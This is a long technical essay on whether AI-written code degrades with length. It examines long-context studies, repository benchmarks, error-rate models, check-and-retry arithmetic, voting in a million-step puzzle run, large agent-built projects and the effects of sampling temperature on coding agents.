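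Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that their performance consistently declined as the input got longer. The company makes search software for AI applications, so it benefits if long prompts work badly, but it has published its code. In the most realistic test, models answered 306 questions about a long chat history, given either the whole history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did better with the short version. Reasoning improved results with both versions but did not eliminate the difference. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked how many days separated two events and wrongly answered that the history did not contain the dates.

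Two further results from Chroma's tests are relevant to code. Performance fell faster as the input got longer when the question and the relevant sentence had few words in common. It also fell when the researchers added decoys, sentences on the same subject that did not answer the question, and some decoys lowered it much more than others. A large project contains many decoys, which might include an old copy of `drag`, a test version and several functions with similar names but different inputs.

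These experiments show that a long context can cause errors, but they are weak evidence of how many it causes now, because the models tested are all more than a year older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The results also make the two views more compatible. If a longer context makes each step less reliable, the error rate in LeCun's formula would rise as the program grows.

### Evidence from real projects

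The tests so far used artificial prompts. Hai, Nguyen and Bui (2024), in *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation*, introduced RepoExec, a set of 355 functions to write for real Python projects. Each prompt includes the function's dependencies, meaning the other functions, classes and variables that the original solution uses. The researchers tried three versions of the prompt, one with the dependencies' full code, one with only their signatures and descriptions, and one with signatures alone. For three of the models, the chance of a correct function at the first attempt was:

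| Model | Full code | Signatures and descriptions | Signatures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B-Python | 38.7% | 33.0% | 35.7% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 27.8% | 18.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 27.3% | 23.2% | 22.6% |

Nearly every model did best when given the full code, as the context view predicts. But more text did not always help, since signatures alone often worked better than signatures with descriptions. Hai and colleagues suspect that the models treated functions with descriptions but no bodies as examples to imitate.

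The prompts averaged only 363 tokens even when they included full code, and they contained the functions that the solution needed. Nothing had dropped out of the context window, and the models had hardly anything to overlook. Yet the best model, DeepSeek-R1, succeeded only 42.6% of the time, so the context window cannot explain its failures.

Some models also ignored functions in the prompt and wrote their own versions. The resulting code may pass the tests, but it is harder to maintain. If a file contains its own copy of the drag formula instead of a call to `drag`, someone who later changes `drag` won't find the copy by searching for calls.

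REPOCOD is harder. It has 980 functions to write, and 50.8% of them depend on code in other files. Liang and colleagues used greedy decoding, so random sampling played no part in the scores. They gave GPT-4o, the best of their ten models, several kinds of context:

| What GPT-4o received besides the task | Functions that need no project code | Functions that need the same file | Functions that need other files |
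|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Functions found by keyword search | 39.3% | 31.1% | 18.7% |
| The rest of the current file | 39.3% | 35.0% | 16.3% |
| Functions that the correct solution calls, and some preceding code | 35.1% | 31.1% | 12.2% |

Without any context, GPT-4o almost never wrote a function that depended on other files. Keyword search raised its score nearly fivefold, which strongly supports the view that missing information matters. In the last row, supplying the functions that the solution calls worked less well than keyword search, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of that view. Context also helped with functions that use nothing from the project. Other code evidently shows the model more than which functions exist, perhaps how the project checks its inputs or handles unusual cases.

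Even with context, more than half of the self-contained functions failed. Liang and colleagues read 30 of GPT-4o's failures and found that the two main causes were poor input handling and wrong or incomplete core logic. Some of these errors may come from not knowing the project's conventions, but much of the problem looks like ordinary misunderstanding of the task.

The absolute scores are out of date. 杨 reports that Gemini 4 Argon helped Google's Chrome team restructure tens of millions of lines of code, cutting the work from months to weeks. This is Google's own success story, and it gives no count of the errors or of the corrections engineers made. Still, the project was hundreds of times larger than the model's context window.

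### Searching instead of reading everything

The main reply to the context view, illustrated by the Chrome project, is that a model with search tools does not need a whole project in its window. A human programmer doesn't memorise the project either. To change `drag`, an agent can search all the files for `drag(` and get back a list of thirty lines, probably under 1,000 tokens. It can then edit each call and search again to check that no old ones remain. The size of the project hardly matters, and if the harness compacts the session halfway through, the agent can repeat the search.

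The reply is convincing for a change like this one, as long as the calls are easy to find. But a Python program can store a function in a table, as in `forces = {"air": drag}`, and call it later with `forces[kind](speed, density)`. A search for `drag(` finds neither line, and a search for `drag` finds only the first, so the agent has to work out that the program calls the function through the table. A copy of the formula under another name is even harder to find.

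Search also depends on looking for the right things. An agent writing new code may not search for an existing function that does the same job, or for a project rule about units. *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language* (2026) gives an example from RepoExec in which an automatic search supplied two related functions, `isdir` and `listdir`, but missed `exists`, which the solution needed.

Retrieving only some of the functions a task requires may help very little. Liang and colleagues grouped the REPOCOD tasks by how many of the required functions the keyword search had found. GPT-4o solved 20.3% of the tasks when the search had found none, 16.4% when it had found up to half, and 41.1% when it had found more than half. The last group had only 73 tasks, and tasks whose dependencies are easy to find may be easier in other ways. But the pattern makes sense for code, because a function that needs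 four others usually fails if one is missing.

Search results also take up space in the context window. If the agent opens thirty 500-line files in full, they come to 150,000 tokens, and the problems of long prompts return. Experiments with harnesses are needed to determine how far managing the context better can prevent this.

Search also can't help when a model has the right text in its context and still writes the wrong code. On RepoExec, giving GPT-3.5 the full code of the dependencies instead of just their signatures raised its score only from 22.6% to 27.3%. Hai and colleagues raised its score from 27.0% to 42.0% with three rounds of running its code, showing it the error messages and letting it try again.

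## The view that errors can be caught and repaired

People who hold the third view accept that models make mistakes and can't read a large project all at once, but they deny that either fact limits the size of program a model can write. They argue that most tokens carry almost no risk, so a program has few places where it is likely to go wrong, and that a model can find and fix mistakes by running the code and trying again. They add that an agent can split the work into small units that each fit easily in the context window.

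### Two error rates instead of one

LeCun's formula gives every token the same chance of being wrong. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, use two rates. In an output of n tokens, they call k of them key tokens. These depend on distant context or general knowledge, and include factual claims, logical operators and references to something earlier. Each is wrong with probability e_key. The other n − k tokens follow from grammar and the nearby text, and each is wrong with a much lower probability e_non. The chance of a correct output is then

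P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Suppose a program of 10,000 tokens has 100 key tokens. Each key token has a 1% chance of being wrong, and each other token has a one-in-a-million chance. All the key tokens are correct 37% of the time, and all the others are correct 99% of the time, so the whole program is correct about 36% of the time. But LeCun's formula also gives about 36% if e is the average error rate per token, which is about 0.01%.

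The disagreement with LeCun is therefore about how k grows. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that a text twice as long has fewer than twice as many key tokens. They consider that k might grow with the square root of the length, grow with its logarithm, or stop growing at some maximum. The table shows how much this growth matters, assuming 90 key tokens in the first 1,000 tokens, an error rate of 1% for key tokens and no errors elsewhere.

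| Growth in the number of key tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 40% | 0.01% | almost 0 |
| With the square root of length | 40% | 6% | 0.01% |
| With the logarithm of length | 40% | 30% | 22% |
| None after the first 90 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Slow growth is plausible for a tool with fifty commands that all work alike, but fifty unrelated features probably need fifty sets of decisions.

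The evidence that k grows slowly is thin. Arbuzov and colleagues describe the share of key tokens as small and stable, at about 9%, but a stable share means that k grows in proportion to length, as in the first row. Their main evidence that k has a maximum is a method that compresses a model's context by 99% and loses less than 1.5% in accuracy. That result concerns how much a model has to read, and a model that needs little of its context might still make thousands of decisions. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates on one benchmark, so they have not fitted their curves to data.

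The ordinary tokens also have to be extremely reliable. If their error rate in the 10,000-token program were one in ten thousand instead of one in a million, the chance that all of them were right would be only 37%. Arbuzov and colleagues expect the error rate of ordinary tokens to approach zero as context accumulates, but the experiments with long prompts found that extra context often made models less accurate.

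### Where models are uncertain in code

The 9% figure comes from natural text, where it is the share of tokens that depend noticeably on distant context. Arbuzov and colleagues also cite work in which changing a carefully chosen 5% to 10% of the tokens reversed a model's decisions. Studies of code usually measure something different, the model's uncertainty at each token, using the entropy

H = −Σ p ln(p)

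where the sum runs over all the candidate tokens. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. It is 0.06 if the probabilities are 99% and 1%, and 0.83 for the earlier example of `n`, `len` and `10` at temperature 1.

In *AdaDec*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a small open-weight model, solve the HumanEval problems with greedy decoding. They compared its failed programs with correct ones and, in 46 failed programs, marked the first token at which the logic departed from a correct solution. For example, the model wrote `return` where a loop should have begun, or `>` instead of `>=`. The median entropy was 1.26 at these tokens and 0.03 at the other 2,889. Forty of the 46 were at the start of a line, where the token determines what kind of statement follows. The right token was often the model's second or third choice. Random sampling can't have caused these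 errors, since the decoding was greedy.

He and colleagues then built a decoder that pauses when entropy is high, extends each of the three most likely tokens by up to five more, and keeps the token with the most probable continuation. Across nine models with up to 8 billion parameters, it paused at an average of 6.75% of tokens. It raised pass@1 by an average of 3.6 points on a version of HumanEval with more tests and by 4.5 points on tasks from real repositories. Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts throughout, gained 3.1 and 1.5 points with the same number of candidates. Extra computation therefore helps more at the uncertain tokens than when it is spread over the whole program. Even with the new decoder, no model passed more than 27% of the repository tasks, which were harder.

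*Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea of key tokens most directly. It counted a token as critical if the model's first choice differed from the reference solution, if the token's entropy exceeded 0.8, or if later tokens drew heavily on it. In four small models, between 5.08% and 10.62% of tokens met at least one of these criteria. This is very close to the range Arbuzov and colleagues give, but the agreement is partly a coincidence, because Duan and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave their method the best scores. Lower thresholds would have produced a larger share.

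One example from Duan and colleagues is a function that should remove the oldest item from a cache. The correct code begins the key step with `next`, to fetch the oldest item from a list that the project keeps. The model wrote `self` instead, and built the rest of the function around the wrong operation. Choosing the right token required information about the project, so the context view explains this error as well. When Duan and colleagues searched the project again at each critical token, the smallest model's pass@1 on one benchmark was 20.0%, compared with 17.0% without the extra searches.

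Uncertainty, however, is an imperfect guide to the tokens that matter. Duan and colleagues found relatively little overlap between the tokens that later code drew on most and those that were uncertain or wrong. Entropy can be low at a wrong token on which the rest of the code depends, and a decoder that checks only entropy won't pause there. A quarter of the errors that He and colleagues marked had an entropy below 0.63.

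*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) found the same concentration in larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers tried to predict which programs were wrong from the average entropy of the five most uncertain tokens. For Qwen3-14B, this average was lower for a correct program than for a wrong one in 73% of comparisons, against 66% when they averaged over the whole program and 50% for guessing. When they gave the same model a correct pseudocode outline of each solution, its score on a set of short Python problems rose from 54% to 98%. The outline may have given away much of the answer, but the model could evidently write nearly all the solutions when it was given the approach.

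Models that reason first can choose an approach before writing code. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that about half the tokens in the reasoning text it examined had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% exceeded 0.672. Words such as "however" and "because" were among the most uncertain tokens, and fragments of source code were among the least. *EARL* (2025) measured more than 210,000 tokens of chip-design code and found that the most uncertain ones governed control and timing.

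The concentration is real, but these measurements don't show whether k levels off in a program of 100,000 lines. The failed programs studied by He and colleagues averaged only 64 tokens.

### What a check is worth

The argument from running code works even if k keeps growing. Suppose an agent writes a program as a series of units, such as functions, and checks each one. An attempt at a unit is wrong with probability q, and the check catches a fraction d of wrong attempts. If the check fails, the agent tries again. Each attempt has three possible outcomes:

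- The unit is correct and passes, with probability 1 − q.
- The unit is wrong but passes, with probability q(1 − d).
- The unit is wrong and fails the check, with probability qd, so the agent starts again.

The agent keeps a unit only after one of the first two outcomes, and together they have a probability of 1 − qd. The chance that a unit it keeps is wrong is therefore

P(wrong | accepted) = q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

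Take a program of 200 units, each with a 10% chance of being wrong at any attempt. With d = 0.95, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.05 / (1 − 0.095), or 0.55% per unit. All 200 units are then correct with probability (1 − 0.0055)²⁰⁰, about 33%. Other checks give these results:

| Wrong attempts caught (d) | Accepted unit is wrong | All 200 units are correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1 in 1.4 billion |
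| 50% | 5.3% | 0.002% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 11% |
| 95% | 0.55% | 33% |
| 99% | 0.11% | 80% |
| 99.9% | 0.011% | 98% |

The model is equally good in every row, so the differences in outcome come from the quality of the check. A much worse model with an excellent check (q = 0.5, d = 0.999) would get all 200 units right 82% of the time, compared with 37% for a much better model with a poor check (q = 0.01, d = 0.5).

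Retrying adds little work. Even with the best check in the table, the agent needs only about 222 attempts to write the 200 units. This depends on checking each unit separately. If the agent could check only the finished program and had to rewrite all of it after each failure, it would need about 1.4 billion attempts on average.

With checks, the chance that the whole program is right still falls exponentially with its length, as in LeCun's argument, but more slowly, because the error rate of accepted units is much lower than the model's own. If the program grows to 2,000 units, that chance falls from 98% to 80% with the best check, and from 33% to 0.002% when d is 0.95, so a longer program needs a better check to have the same chance of being right.

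The weakest part of the argument is the formula's assumption that attempts and checks fail independently. A model that has misunderstood the order of the inputs to `drag` will probably make the same mistake on every retry, and if it also writes the test, the expected answer may contain the mistake too. If one unit in a hundred has a flaw that every attempt repeats and the check can't detect, the 98% in the table falls to 13%.

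Repair can also fail because real tests sometimes reject correct code, as the faulty ones in SWE-bench Verified did. An agent that retries until such a test passes may replace a correct unit with a wrong one. Units that each pass their own checks may also not work together.

### A million steps without an error

The most striking result for this view comes from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, make all of them correctly.

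Each move used a separate call to the model. Each prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, so the context never grew. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, which went into the next prompt.

The system had no test for whether a move was right, so it took votes. It asked the same question several times and accepted the first answer to get k votes more than any other. If each answer is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right move wins with probability

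P(right move wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, a run of a million moves with a single answer per move would practically never succeed. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes cuts the error rate to about one in a million, and the whole run succeeds 35% of the time. A lead of three, which Meyerson and colleagues used, cuts the error rate to one in a billion, and the run succeeds 99.9% of the time. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a far longer task would need only a few more votes per move.

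Random sampling helped here, because voting achieves nothing if every answer is the same. The first vote on each move used temperature 0 and the later ones 0.1. In two test runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong in both. But errors were not fully independent in the main run, where one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues found that about 10% of answers longer than 700 tokens were wrong, against roughly 0.1% of shorter ones. They discarded answers that exceeded 750 tokens or had the wrong format, which reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

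Meyerson and colleagues distinguish having insights from executing a plan, and they tested only execution. Their prompt supplied the strategy, that strategy allowed one right move from each position, and a short description of the disks contained everything the next call needed. Programming is much less orderly, because a programmer has to decide how to divide the work, and the next function may depend on any part of the project. Two correct functions also rarely have the same text, so the system would have to compare what they do.

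Voting also can't correct an error that the model usually makes. If the right answer has a 40% chance and a single wrong answer has 60%, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the right answer's chance to 23%. The method suits mechanical jobs best, such as correcting the thirty calls to `drag` once somebody has listed them. But the experiment refutes the claim that a small error rate per step must ruin a very long task, since GPT-4.1 mini made many wrong moves and the voting removed them all.

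### Large programs written by agents

The argument can be tested on real software that agents wrote in 2026. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Carlini works at Anthropic but is frank about the compiler's faults. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code in the language Rust over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

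At ten tokens a line, the finished program has about a million tokens. The agents generated 140 million, or about 139 others for each token they kept, including commands, tests and code that they later replaced. LeCun's formula applies to text that a model writes once from beginning to end, so it doesn't describe this project.

Each session began with an empty context. The agents kept notes on progress and failed approaches in the project's files and read them in each new session. To claim a job, an agent created a small file named after the job, which stopped the others from starting the same work. The agent then merged its changes into the shared code, and the harness started a new session.

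Carlini spent most of the effort on the checks, and warns that Claude will solve the wrong problem unless they are "nearly perfect". When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug while building Linux, Carlini brought in GCC, an established compiler. The harness compiled a random selection of the files with the new compiler and the rest, which was most of them, with GCC. If the result failed, the fault had to involve that selection, and the harness could narrow it down further. But some pairs of files failed together although each worked separately, so checking files one by one was not enough.

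The finished compiler still had serious faults. It couldn't produce compact enough code for one early stage of booting Linux on ordinary PC processors, so it used GCC for that stage. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a runnable program, were buggy. It failed to compile some projects, and the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all its optimisations turned off. Towards the end, new features and fixes frequently broke things that had worked. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the limitations but didn't fully succeed. Chris Lattner, who has created several widely used compilers, reviewed the code and compared it to a "competent textbook implementation", as quoted by the developer Simon Willison.

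Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with the evaluation group METR, tests agents on similar jobs under controlled conditions. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code, but it can read the documentation and run the original. The new version must produce exactly the same output on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of them hidden. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that the job would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed all but one of the 2,001 tests, failing on a rarely used command for dates.

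The harness used compaction, and one run lasted 19 days. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Opus 4.7 led with 56% and every model failed the most complex programs, according to the news site The Decoder. The original programs are public, so models may have memorised some of their code, but agents also rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation in Epoch AI's screening.

The largest example is the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude wrote in 11 days in August 2026, according to Anthropic. It consists of 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. At ten tokens a line, it would fill a million-token context window about 130 times. The agents that wrote it shared the work through a tree of linked statements that recorded which theorems depended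 on which, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab whose members helped build the system.

The check had to catch more than 99.9% of errors. By the formula for accepted errors, with 29,500 units and q = 0.1, a 99.9% catch rate would give only a 4% chance that everything was right. Lean is far stricter than that, and it also checks that the theorems fit together. However, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since patched, that made Lean accept a very short false proof of the same theorem.

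Most software has no checker like Lean, and for some large projects checking now takes longer than writing. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) reports that agents helped GitHub move the core of its Copilot coding tool to 800,000 lines of Rust. Other agents rewrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in Rust in 11 days in May for $165,000. *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026), a sceptical review, found that Bun had not released a new version by 27 July and that the number of open proposals for changes from its automated account had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. The number of open proposals doesn't measure the number of bugs, but people or tests still have to decide on each proposal.

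Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) gives a similar account of the service that customers' programs use to reach Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week. Showing that it behaved like the old service was harder, because users of a live system rely on quirks that no test covers. Anthropic used the old version as the standard, and teams of agents found and fixed the differences. Agents in these projects could check their results against GCC, the original gotree or the old service, but someone who asks for a new scientific simulation often has no such reference.

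## Does random sampling itself make the code wrong?

Someone who has nothing to check a program against might try to prevent errors with greedy decoding, which removes randomness by always taking the model's most likely token. Randomness could do harm in two ways. It could make results vary, so that an agent solves 60 tasks out of 100 on every run but a different 60 each time. It could also make results worse on average, so that the same agent would solve 70 with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding prevents errors only if randomness lowers the average.

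### The case for the likeliest token

Simple arithmetic suggests that random sampling does make code wrong. Suppose a program's correctness depends on 20 token choices, and at each one the model gives the right token a probability of 90% and a wrong token 10%. Greedy decoding gets all 20 right every time, while sampling at temperature 1 does so with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Now suppose that at one of the 20 choices, the right token has a probability of only 40% and a wrong one has 60%. Greedy decoding then always fails, while sampling succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁹ × 0.4, or about 5%. Sampling therefore hurts far more when the model ranks every right token first than it helps when the model ranks a wrong token first.

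A less likely token often leads to a different but equally correct program, and an agent that draws a bad token may still notice the failure and fix it. The arithmetic leaves out both possibilities because it counts every less likely token as a permanent error. Greedy decoding could also cause errors if the model keeps returning to the same failed idea. Only experiments can show the net effect of random sampling.

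### Temperature 0 against the usual settings

Bjarnason and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They tested three open-weight models in two harnesses on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each combination ran ten times at the temperature that the model's developers suggest and ten times at temperature 0, which makes 60,000 runs. The average scores included these:

| Model | Harness | Suggested temperature | Score at that temperature | Score at temperature 0 |
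|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 20.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 22.3% |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 63.8% |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% | 35.4% |

In these comparisons, greedy decoding never beat random sampling by more than half a point, and it badly hurt DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding agents. In R2E-Gym at temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview scored lower than the original Qwen3-32B, so greedy decoding cancelled the whole benefit of the training. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems. The training may explain this, if DeepSWE-preview learned from randomly sampled runs and greedy decoding then led it into situations it had rarely met.

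The Devstral-2 results are weaker evidence about the effect of random sampling than they seem, because a temperature of 0.2 is already close to greedy decoding. With the scores of 2, 1 and 0 used earlier for `n`, `len` and `10`, the model would pick `n` 99.3% of the time at that setting. Changing the temperature moved Devstral-2's score by less than one point, compared with nearly 29 points for changing the harness.

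Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0, because lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. The repetitive loops that Holtzman and colleagues saw in GPT-2 are weak evidence about current models on their own, but Google's warning suggests that some much newer models have a version of the same weakness.

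Sampling settings have little effect on other models. Roush and colleagues gave 175 programming problems to Qwen3.8-27B, which reasons before it answers. It solved between 61% and 64% of them with every sampler they tried, at temperatures up to 1. None of these results show the advantage for greedy decoding expected from the arithmetic, which suggests that most of the less likely tokens a model draws at ordinary settings are harmless or that the model recovers from them.

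### Above temperature 1

Randomness can certainly ruin code if there is enough of it. Roush and colleagues tested 29 open-weight models with 1 to 122 billion parameters on coding, mathematics, long writing and long reading. Their coding agents used models from the Qwen3.5 family on SWE-bench Verified. Besides top-k, top-p and min-p, they tried three newer samplers:

- Top-H limits the entropy of the set of candidates, here to 40% of the entropy of the full distribution.
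- P-less keeps every token whose probability is at least the chance that two random draws would give the same token.
- Top-nσ (top-n-sigma) keeps every token whose score lies within n standard deviations of the highest score.

In the test closest to ordinary use, Qwen3.5-9B worked on 50 issues with up to 500 steps for each and a context window of 262,000 tokens. It resolved this many:

| Sampler | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 |
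|---|---|---|
| None (any token in the vocabulary) | 46% | 0% |
| Top-p at 0.9 | 46% | 0% |
| Min-p at 0.1 | 46% | 48% |
| Top-H at 0.4 | 56% | 18% |
| P-less | 48% | 58% |
| Top-nσ with n = 1 | 52% | 52% |

The samplers did about equally well at temperature 1. Scores ranged from 46% to 56%, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With only 50 issues, luck alone can easily move a score by seven points, so there could still be a real difference of a few points. The model did as well with no sampler at all as with top-p. The "unreliable tail" of unlikely tokens that made GPT-2 incoherent seems to have too little probability in this model to matter at temperature 1.

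At temperature 2, agents using top-p, top-k or Top-H resolved none of 100 issues. Roush and colleagues then compared top-p, Top-H and top-nσ on 100 new issues with three Qwen3.5 models. Top-nσ resolved 46, 62 and 53 of them, while top-p and Top-H again resolved none. With a loose sampler, the agents' commands turned into garbled text within a few turns. Anybody would notice this failure, so we can learn little from it about the plausible but wrong line of code that worries somebody writing a simulation.

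The collapse also happens above the temperatures people ordinarily use for code, but it starts below 2. On the 175 programming problems, top-p at 0.95 fell to 51% at temperature 1.3, while min-p, P-less, Top-H and top-nσ stayed at 63%. Someone who raises an open-weight model's temperature a little to get more varied attempts could lose a fifth of the successes without knowing why.

### Why some samplers survive

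Most samplers choose from probabilities that the temperature has already flattened, so they admit more tokens as the temperature rises. Roush and colleagues counted the candidate tokens at each step of long stories. Between temperatures 1 and 2, the median count rose from 1 to 21 for P-less and from 1 to 54 for Top-H, but stayed at 1 for top-nσ. For top-p, as noted earlier, it jumped to about 90,000.

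Top-nσ is immune because of how it sets its threshold. If z_max is the highest score and σ is the standard deviation of all the scores, it keeps token i when

z_i ≥ z_max − nσ

Raising the temperature to T divides every score by T, and so divides z_max and σ by T as well. The condition becomes

z_i / T ≥ z_max / T − nσ / T

which is the original condition again once both sides are multiplied by T. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, σ is about 0.82, so for n = 1 the threshold is 1.18 and only `n` passes. At T = 2 the scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, the threshold is 0.59, and still only `n` passes.

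Top-k sampling limits the choice to a fixed number of tokens, but this doesn't help enough if the number is too large. In these tests it always allowed about 50, even where the model was almost certain of the next token, and it failed along with top-p. For example, after `range` in a line of Python, the only sensible next token is an opening bracket. Top-k at 50 also allows 49 others, and a high temperature makes them more likely to be chosen.

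The compounding view is strongest here. If bad candidates together hold 5% of the probability for each token at some high temperature, a 50-token command avoids all of them only 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰), and a single malformed command can end a run. If they hold one part in 100,000, the same command avoids them 99.95% of the time. Roush and colleagues describe failure in long texts as small sampling errors that accumulate and push the model further from text it can handle.

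Their own results suggest that the description does not extend to temperature 1. They forced ten models to write 16,000-token stories and had another language model grade the text at intervals. At temperature 1, the scores started at about 5 out of 10 and fell to about 2.5, whichever sampler the models used. Top-nσ usually leaves only one token to choose from, yet quality fell just as far with it, so something other than unlucky draws must explain most of the decline. The test is unusual, though, because the models could not stop when the story was over.

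Another of their experiments separates the effect of randomness from the effect of bad candidates. They reversed the usual order by choosing the candidate tokens at temperature 1 and only then applying a higher temperature to those that remained. With Top-H, min-p and P-less, text quality held up even at temperature 3, scoring 4.1 to 4.6 out of 10, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 in the usual order. Evidently the damage comes from letting in bad candidates, and spreading the probability more evenly among sensible ones does little harm.

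Top-p recovered only partly. At temperature 1, it kept a median of two candidates, but the average was 73 because it kept a very large number at some uncertain steps.

### A long context makes loose sampling worse

Random sampling also interacts with the length of the context. Roush and colleagues hid 16 values in novels of 8,000 to a million tokens and asked models to retrieve each one. At temperature 1 the samplers did about equally well at every length. At 1.5 the samplers that let in unlikely tokens did worse, and the gap widened as the text got longer. At a million tokens, the models retrieved this share of the values:

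| Sampler at temperature 1.5 | Values retrieved from a million tokens |
|---|---|
| P-less | 78% |
| Top-nσ | 75% |
| Min-p | 73% |
| Top-p | 59% |
| None | 48% |

Roush and colleagues' explanation is that models are less certain of an answer when it lies in a longer text. With greedy decoding, the entropy at the first token of the answer rose from 0.02 at 8,000 tokens to 0.37 at a million. A sampler that allows unlikely tokens then picks wrong digits more often. I expect the same problem with function names and the order of a function's inputs, though nobody has run this test on code.

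Even the tightest samplers missed about a quarter of the values at a million tokens, so most of the difficulty there comes from the context rather than from random sampling. One result suggests that loose sampling also matters a little at temperature 1. Roush and colleagues tested models on 503 questions about texts of up to 120,000 tokens, and the models answered 39.5% correctly with top-nσ and 36.6% with top-p.

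### Runs that differ at temperature 0

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) does little to reduce variation between runs. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran the same benchmark ten times without changing anything, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the model, harness and temperature. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym ranged from 21.4% to 26.4% at temperature 0.6, and from 19.8% to 25.2% at temperature 0. The spread between runs was no smaller at temperature 0 for any of the models, and sometimes it was larger.

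Lucky and unlucky results largely cancel out in a total over 500 tasks, so the total shows little of the variation that a user with a single task faces. In R2E-Gym at temperature 1, DeepSWE-preview solved 15.5% of the tasks on all five attempts and 52.9% on at least one, so the outcome changed between attempts on 37% of the tasks.

The variation also makes small improvements hard to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that showing a gain of two points typically takes about nine full runs of each agent, and showing a gain of one point takes 36. If a benchmark is run once at temperature 0.2 and once at 0, a two-point rise in the score is almost no evidence that the temperature change caused it.

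Runs of the same task diverge early, often within the first few percent of their tokens. For DeepSWE-preview in the nano-agent harness, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0 (greedy decoding). Greedy decoding therefore delays the first difference by only a sentence or two in a run of many thousands of tokens.

In one example, Qwen3-32B was run twice at temperature 0 on the same task, which was to add a method to a class in Django, a Python web framework. Both runs produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run looked in one particular file, put the method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

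The two runs also differed in many later choices, so it would be going too far to blame the failure on the word "search". But neither word was a mistake. A formula like LeCun's, which multiplies the chances of a wrong token, doesn't account for a token that is not itself wrong but happens to lead towards a harder path.

An older experiment found the same thing in short programs. Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to solve each of 829 problems five times. At temperature 1, 48% to 76% of the problems, depending on which of three collections they came from, had no test on which all the programs gave the same output. On 39.6% of the HumanEval problems, one program passed every test and another passed none. Temperature 0 reduced the variation but did not remove it.

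Those models are long out of date, so the percentages don't apply to current ones. But it is still true that if a test has only one right answer and two programs give different answers, at least one of the programs is wrong.

### Why temperature 0 still varies

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the differences must come from how the scores are calculated. Rounding causes them, because computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits, and the result of a long sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions.

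A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4 depending on the order in which it adds them. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a language model performs a vast number of such sums for each token.

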